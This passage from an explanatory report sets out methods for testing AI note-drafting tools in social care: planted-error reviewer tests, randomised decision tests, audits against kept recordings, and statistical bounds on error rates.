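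Evaluators measure the share of planted errors that workers correct before signing, separately for each kind of error. They should also record how long each check took and how many days after the visit it happened. They should count the correct statements that workers wrongly changed, because a worker could remove every invented risk by deleting every alarming sentence, including the true ones.

The workload in these tests has to be realistic. Eichler (2026), in *Worcestershire council eyes AI as 22 social care roles face axe*, reported in November that an AI tool could help replace more than 20 jobs that the county council was cutting. If the remaining staff then had more drafts to check, the share of errors caught before the cuts would be a poor guide to the share caught afterwards.

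A small test gives only a rough estimate. If workers caught 18 of 30 planted omissions, the measured catch rate would be 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 41% and 77%. A council planning to rely on review as its main safeguard would need to plant more than 30 omissions.

The Home Office could have used this method to learn more from its faulty summaries. It was right not to use them in real claims, but decision-makers could have reviewed them in a training exercise with the names changed.

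### One case, three records

A decision test measures whether errors in the record change professionals' risk judgments and decisions. Each professional judges a given case only once, from one of three versions assigned at random: the AI-drafted record after a worker has checked it, a record that a worker wrote without the tool, or the full recording or file. Everyone answers the same questions about how likely serious harm is, what they would do next, and how soon.

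Suppose 40 people read each version of a case about a dangerous home. Thirty of those who read the full source choose a visit (75%), compared with 26 of those who read the human record (65%) and 20 of those who read the AI record (50%). Both records seem to have reassured their readers, the AI record more so. But with so few readers, the 15-point gap between the two records could easily be due to chance. The council would need about 170 readers for each version to have an 80% probability of detecting a real gap of that size.

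That comes to 510 judgments, or ten different cases for each of 51 professionals. The test would need somewhat more judgments if answers about the same case, or from the same person, were closely alike. Most of the cases should be near the threshold for acting, where a lost fact is most likely to change the decision. Some should describe safe homes, because a tool could also cause needless visits. The council should report results for safe and dangerous homes separately, since false alarms and false reassurance could cancel out in a single average.

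The result won't show which sentence caused the difference. To find out, the evaluators can restore one fact to the AI record, such as the wardrobe, and give the revised record to new readers. If many more of them order a visit, omitting that fact was a consequential error.

### Audits against kept recordings

The fifth test is an audit of real visits, which is the only way to find out how a tool handles families who interrupt each other, mumble and leave the room. The audit begins after launch, but the council has to arrange beforehand to keep some recordings past the supplier's usual deletion date.

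Each month the council selects visits at random, asks the families for permission and keeps those recordings until the audit is finished. An auditor lists the important facts from the recording before seeing any note. She then compares her list with the tool's draft and with the note the worker signed, to see which errors the tool made and which remained after the worker's review. She also checks whether the recording supports each statement in the draft and the signed note. Automated checks can flag more notes to examine, but they can't replace the random sample. Fox and colleagues found that such checks miss many omissions.

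Auditors miss errors, and having a second auditor check the same records gives a rough estimate of how many. If one finds 12 serious errors, the other finds 10, and 8 are on both lists, together they have found 14. The second auditor found 8 of the first one's 12, or two-thirds. If she finds two-thirds of all serious errors, her 10 imply a total of 15, so both auditors probably missed one. The estimate is too low if both tend to overlook the same errors, which is likely with subtle omissions.

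Consent can bias the sample of recorded visits. A woman whose partner controls whom she talks to may be less willing to let the council keep a recording, and an error in her record could be among the most dangerous. The recordings also leave out anything silent, such as a bruise or a child's glance at the door. Scripted visits can include cases like hers, and they can include silent details because the scriptwriters know what the worker could see.

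| Test | Omissions | Softened wording | Fabricated details | Effect on decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted visits | Finds missing planted facts | Finds it if markers score severity, certainty and agency | Finds them if markers check every statement | Not measured |
| Pairs | Finds losses that differ between versions | Finds it, especially when the risk fact itself varies | Finds additions that differ between versions | Not measured |
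| Planted errors | Measures how many reviewers restore | Measures how much reviewers correct | Measures how many reviewers remove | Not measured |
| Decision test | Included in the combined effect | Included in the combined effect | Included in the combined effect | Measured directly |
| Audits | Finds missing facts that were audible | Finds it if auditors compare the wording | Finds unsupported statements while the recording exists | Not measured |

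### How many cases are enough

A tool that makes a serious error in one of every 100 cases has about a one-in-four chance of making none in a test of 140. A council that finds no serious errors in a test of that size therefore can't conclude that they are too rare to worry about.

The usual way to express this is to find the highest error rate that would still produce a clean run 5% of the time. If p is the true rate, the chance that one case is free of serious error is 1 − p, so for 140 independent cases:

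(1 − p)¹⁴⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/140) ≈ 0.021, or 2.1%

This is a 95% upper bound. An agency that handled 1,200 cases a month could still have about 25 with a serious error. The calculation is only an illustration, although the two numbers resemble those for the Disclosure and Barring Service's tool.

| Test cases, none with a serious error | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Equivalent in 1,200 cases a month |
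|---|---|---|
| 15 | 18.1% | 217 |
| 140 | 2.1% | 25 |
| 299 | 1.0% | 12 |
| 598 | 0.5% | 6 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 1 |

A single serious error among the 140 would raise the bound to about 3.3%, or 40 cases a month.

All these figures assume that the markers find every error. If they found only half, as the unaided clinicians did with important omissions in the experiment by Bedi and colleagues, the true rate could still be 4.2%, or about 51 cases a month, even when the test found no errors. The cases must also be independent and resemble the agency's real work. Running 14 scripts ten times each produces 140 notes but covers only 14 family situations, and a tool that handles all of them may still fail in a different one.

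No test can show that the rate of consequential errors is zero, so the council has to decide beforehand what rate it will accept. The acceptable rate depends partly on what later safeguards catch. A tool that often omits a risk fact may be acceptable if reviewers reliably restore it, but the council needs a measurement of how often they do before it can rely on them.

### Comparing the tool with human records

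Social workers also forget, soften and occasionally invent details, so a tool's error rate is hard to interpret without theirs. To compare the two fairly, a council can have two workers attend the same scripted visit, one using the tool and the other taking notes as usual, then swap methods for the next visit. Markers score both finished records against the script, and the council records how long each took.

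Tests can't treat the human record as the correct answer. The government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, in a passage that Open Rights Group's lawyers quote, points out that no tool can beat a human benchmark that is assumed to be perfect. It also asks what a tool should be compared with: "The work of an expert? An average worker?" For a council choosing between the tool and its present arrangements, the right comparison is an ordinary worker with an ordinary caseload. A record written by an expert with ample time would show how much better both the tool's and the worker's records could be.

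Totals can hide serious omissions here too. Suppose that across ten visits the human records keep 24 of 40 risk facts and the AI-assisted records keep 30. The tool may well be better overall. But if the human records kept every direct account of violence and the AI-assisted records lost three, the council would need to fix that new problem before adopting the tool. It could ask workers to write down any accounts of violence before they open the draft, then repeat the test.

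### Staged cases and disagreements between experts

Scripted visits are easier for the tool than real ones, because actors tend to finish their sentences and scriptwriters often make important facts sound important. The council can make the tests more realistic by staging visits in an occupied flat with a television on, giving actors facts to reveal instead of lines to recite, and including people who say very little, the group for whom Kingston's transcripts worked least well. The results will probably still be optimistic. A tool that omits a report of throat-grabbing in a quiet room is unlikely to do better in a noisy kitchen, so the council can act on a failure immediately, but a pass should lead only to a small, closely audited launch.

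A decision test can be used even when experts disagree about what to do for a family, as they often do, because it compares two groups of readers instead of checking decisions against a correct answer. If 60% of those who read the full source would order a visit, and 60% of those who read the AI record would too, the record has probably not shifted the group's overall judgment, even though 40% of each group disagree with the rest. Wide disagreement makes real shifts harder to detect, so the test needs more readers.

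The full source is an imperfect standard for judging decisions based on the AI record. People given an hour of recording may miss a remark that a good summary puts in its first line, and readers of the summary would then make the better decision. The scripted cases help because the scriptwriters know which homes are dangerous. When readers of the AI record and readers of the source disagree, evaluators can check whose judgment is closer to the known facts.

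### Cost, and models that change

Few small councils could run all five tests alone, but the largest task, the scripted visits, would take less time than it seems. If each of 140 visits takes a social worker and two actors an hour, and two markers then spend an hour each on the draft, the total is 700 hours, plus the time to write the scripts. The 29 practitioners in Kent's pilot reported saving about 203 hours a week between them, so the visits and marking would use about three and a half weeks of that saving.

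Councils could also share the work, since many use the same few products. A national body could commission the scripts, test each product and publish the results, leaving each council to test its own templates and reviewers. Social Work Today's *'Biased outputs' and 'hallucinations'* (2026) reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute has called for a What Works Centre for AI in Public Services, which could do this. Councils already exchange experience in groups commissioned by the Department for Education, according to Social Finance's *Facilitating the national conversation on AI in children's social care* (2026). Whoever runs the tests should keep some scripts secret so that suppliers cannot adjust their products to pass them.

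Test results apply only to the version of a product that was tested. The asylum summaries went live about 18 months after their pilot ended. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) reported in January that the Home Office planned to use ChatGPT-4. If the Home Office has since moved to a newer model, the pilot's 9% figure describes a tool no longer in use. Otherwise, the tool runs on a model several generations old. A new speech recogniser or a reworded template can also change the drafts.

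Repeating the whole programme after every update would be impractical, but the council can run its recordings of the scripted visits, whose facts it already knows, through the new version within hours. Markers then need to check only the drafts in which a risk fact has changed or a new statement has appeared. This works only if the contract requires the supplier to announce each change and keep the old version available until the council has compared the two. The decision test and the reviewer test need repeating less often, mainly when the drafts or the workload change noticeably.
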